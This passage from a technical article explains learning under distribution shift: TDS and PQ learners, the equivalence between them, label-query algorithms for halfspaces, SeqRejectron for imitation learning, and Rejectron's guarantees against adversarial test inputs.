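The same method gives tolerant TDS learners for these rules, but a tolerance of about $\varepsilon$ is too small to help much between hospitals. A learner with a target error of 5% only has to accept shifts up to a distance on the order of 0.05, and the hospitals above are at least 0.82 apart, so it may still reject the whole test set. A PQ learner can label the patches that resemble the training data.

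### Why refusing a test set is as hard as rejecting single inputs

A PQ learner, which decides about each test input, becomes a TDS learner, which decides about the whole test set, if it counts its rejections and refuses the set when there are too many. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proved that the reverse conversion is also possible if the training distribution may be anything. An efficient TDS learner for a set of rules can then be turned into an efficient PQ learner for the same rules, even though deciding about a whole set looks easier than deciding about each input.

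If the TDS learner accepts, its rule already satisfies the PQ definition without rejecting anything. If it refuses, it has detected a difference between the two distributions, and the construction uses this to sort individual inputs. Suppose the learner takes a test set of 1,000 inputs. It accepts 99% of the time when they all come from the training distribution, but only 49% of the time when they all come from the test distribution. Replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time lowers the chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.05 points or more. The learner's response to an input in that position is weak evidence of which distribution the input came from.

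Klivans and colleagues strengthen this evidence by repeatedly dividing the inputs into regions and running the TDS learner again in each one. They stop dividing a region when one of these conditions holds:

- The TDS learner accepts there, so its rule labels the region.
- Almost only test inputs reach the region, so the classifier abstains there, which hardly affects training-like inputs.
- Almost only training inputs reach the region, so any label will do, because few test inputs are there to be mislabelled.

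Ordinary boosting, the usual way of combining weak classifiers, wouldn't work because it alters the input distribution by changing how much each input counts. The TDS learner might accept one of these altered distributions and return a rule that works only on that distribution.

The equivalence implies that TDS learning is hard for simple rules, because PQ learning was already known to be. If the training distribution can be anything, an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces would yield an efficient algorithm for learning intersections of several halfspaces. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning an intersection of even two. TDS learning of halfspaces is similarly hard when every input lies well away from the boundary.

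Rejectron needs moderate sample sizes, but computing time is the obstacle. To search for a competing rule, it must find the halfspace that makes the fewest errors, even when none fits the data perfectly, and that problem is NP-hard. The faster algorithms above avoid it by assuming a simple training distribution. The equivalence shows that some such restriction is necessary unless the conjectured hardness is wrong.

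### Asking for labels in advance

Label queries can replace an assumption about the distribution. Klivans and colleagues let the learner query the true label of any point it chooses, as long as it does so before it receives the test inputs. With these queries, PQ learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time for every training and test distribution.

The algorithm generates random points, queries their labels, and averages the points after reversing the sign of those with a negative label. This average has approximately the same direction as the true halfspace's weight vector. The classifier then labels inputs far from the estimated boundary and leaves the others for later. If too many training inputs lie near the boundary, a change of coordinates called a Forster transform moves a reasonable share of them away from it. The algorithm repeats this on the remaining training inputs until it can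 label nearly all of them.

With high probability, the resulting classifier makes no errors on the inputs it accepts. This guarantee is much stronger than Rejectron's, and the method doesn't use the unlabelled test inputs, but it needs many labels. With the constants in the published algorithm, nine features and a tolerance of 5% would require more than a billion queries, although a practical version would probably need far fewer. The queries can also be points that no real patient would produce, such as a patch of random noise, which a pathologist couldn't label as containing tumour or not.

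### Learning when to stop

Distribution shift is harder to handle when an agent makes a series of decisions, because one bad action can lead it into situations it never trained on. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies PQ learning to imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert. The agent sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in the test environment. For example, a car might train on dashboard video and steering commands from one city, but only on video from another.

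The agent may stop at any point. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and its expected cost in the test environment before it stops must be little more than the expert's over the same period.

The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses a policy for the agent to follow that fits the expert's recorded actions. It also chooses a small set of validators, which are other policies that fit those actions. The agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the policy it is following. With a good set of validators, at least one should disagree by the time that policy is about to depart from the expert.

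To see why a small set is enough, suppose we draw $K$ validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the further policy disagrees before any of the validators does is at most $1/(K+1)$. A game-theoretic argument then gives a way to choose validators that works about as well against every policy that fits the data, including the expert's. With 19 validators, the agent would stop too late on at most 5% of the recorded test runs, on average over the choice of validators.

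If Rejectron were run separately at each step, the number of recorded runs needed would grow with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for runs of 100 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this factor if the total loss over a run stays bounded, as it does when only a few steps can go badly wrong. These figures are for policies that always take the same action in the same situation. For policies that act at random, the agent stops when accumulated differences in action probabilities exceed a limit, and the number of labelled runs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

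The guarantee does not include any losses after the agent stops. This is reasonable if a human takes over or a car can pull off the road, but stopping on a motorway could be worse than an imperfect turn.

### Hostile test inputs

Test inputs can also come from someone who wants the classifier to fail. Spammers alter explicit images to get past filters, often with obvious changes such as a large coloured rectangle. If the model adapts to its test batch, an attacker can also submit a few chosen inputs that change how it labels other people's inputs.

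If a layer recomputes its mean from each batch, an attacker who alters a few patches can cause errors on the others. With the darkness scores used earlier, an ordinary batch of 64 patches has a mean of 5. Replacing four average patches with ones that score 29 raises the mean to 6.5. The layer then subtracts 1.5 too much from every score, and the classifier misses about 24% of the tumour patches the attacker didn't touch. Methods that also update the model's parameters can carry these errors into later batches.

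Rejectron uses test inputs more cautiously. It fits $h$ before seeing any of them, so an attacker can affect which inputs it accepts but can't change the label it would give to an accepted one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for an attacker who knows the training data, the rule, the algorithm and the original test set, and who may replace any number of test inputs with anything. With high probability, however the attacker does this, the share of the test set that is accepted and wrong is at most

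$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2v \log_2 2n}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and the share that the attacker left alone but Rejectron rejects is also at most $\varepsilon^*$. The true rule must still determine the labels of the new inputs.

For linear rules over nine features and 10,000 inputs, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 17%, so an attacker who replaces 1,000 inputs could succeed with all of them without violating the guarantee. With 600,000 inputs, $\varepsilon^*$ falls to 2.6%. Kalai and Kanade's version has a smaller error term, about 3% for 10,000 inputs, but adds the loss from abstaining on the replaced inputs.

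Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one image that a classifier got wrong and added 3,000 almost identical copies to the test set. An ordinary classifier with an abstention option decides about each image separately, so if it accepts one copy, it will probably accept thousands. SelectiveNet, a leading method of this kind, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% under attack. (Half of the attacked test set consisted of ordinary letters, so the 77% presumably refers to the copies alone.)

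The paper's own method in this experiment was a simplified relative of Rejectron. It trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected images that looked too much like test images. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it kept, because thousands of near-copies are easy to recognise as a group. SelectiveNet also did well when the unusual test images were capital letters instead, with an error rate of 0.8%. Comparing the whole test set with the training set therefore mattered most against the attacker.

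### The distance to large neural networks

That experiment used a random forest and a small network, and the simplified method doesn't have Rejectron's guarantee. The proofs for fast algorithms cover halfspaces, decision trees, small logical formulas and similar rules, mostly when the training inputs are normally distributed or uniformly random, which images of tissue are not.

Rejectron allows any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, but the sample sizes become enormous. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, limiting rejections in training to 5% and test errors to 10% would require about 80 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs.

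Flexible networks also cause a problem for Rejectron, as they did for Rosenfeld and Garg's critic. If a large network can recognise which hospital a patch came from, a perfect search would find a competitor that makes Rejectron reject nearly the whole test set. A weaker search could miss a plausible competitor, such as the shape rule, which would void the guarantee on errors. Methods like DivDis, which train disagreeing heads in one network, avoid the near-total rejection because they are biased towards simple competitors, but there is no proof that the true rule is among them.
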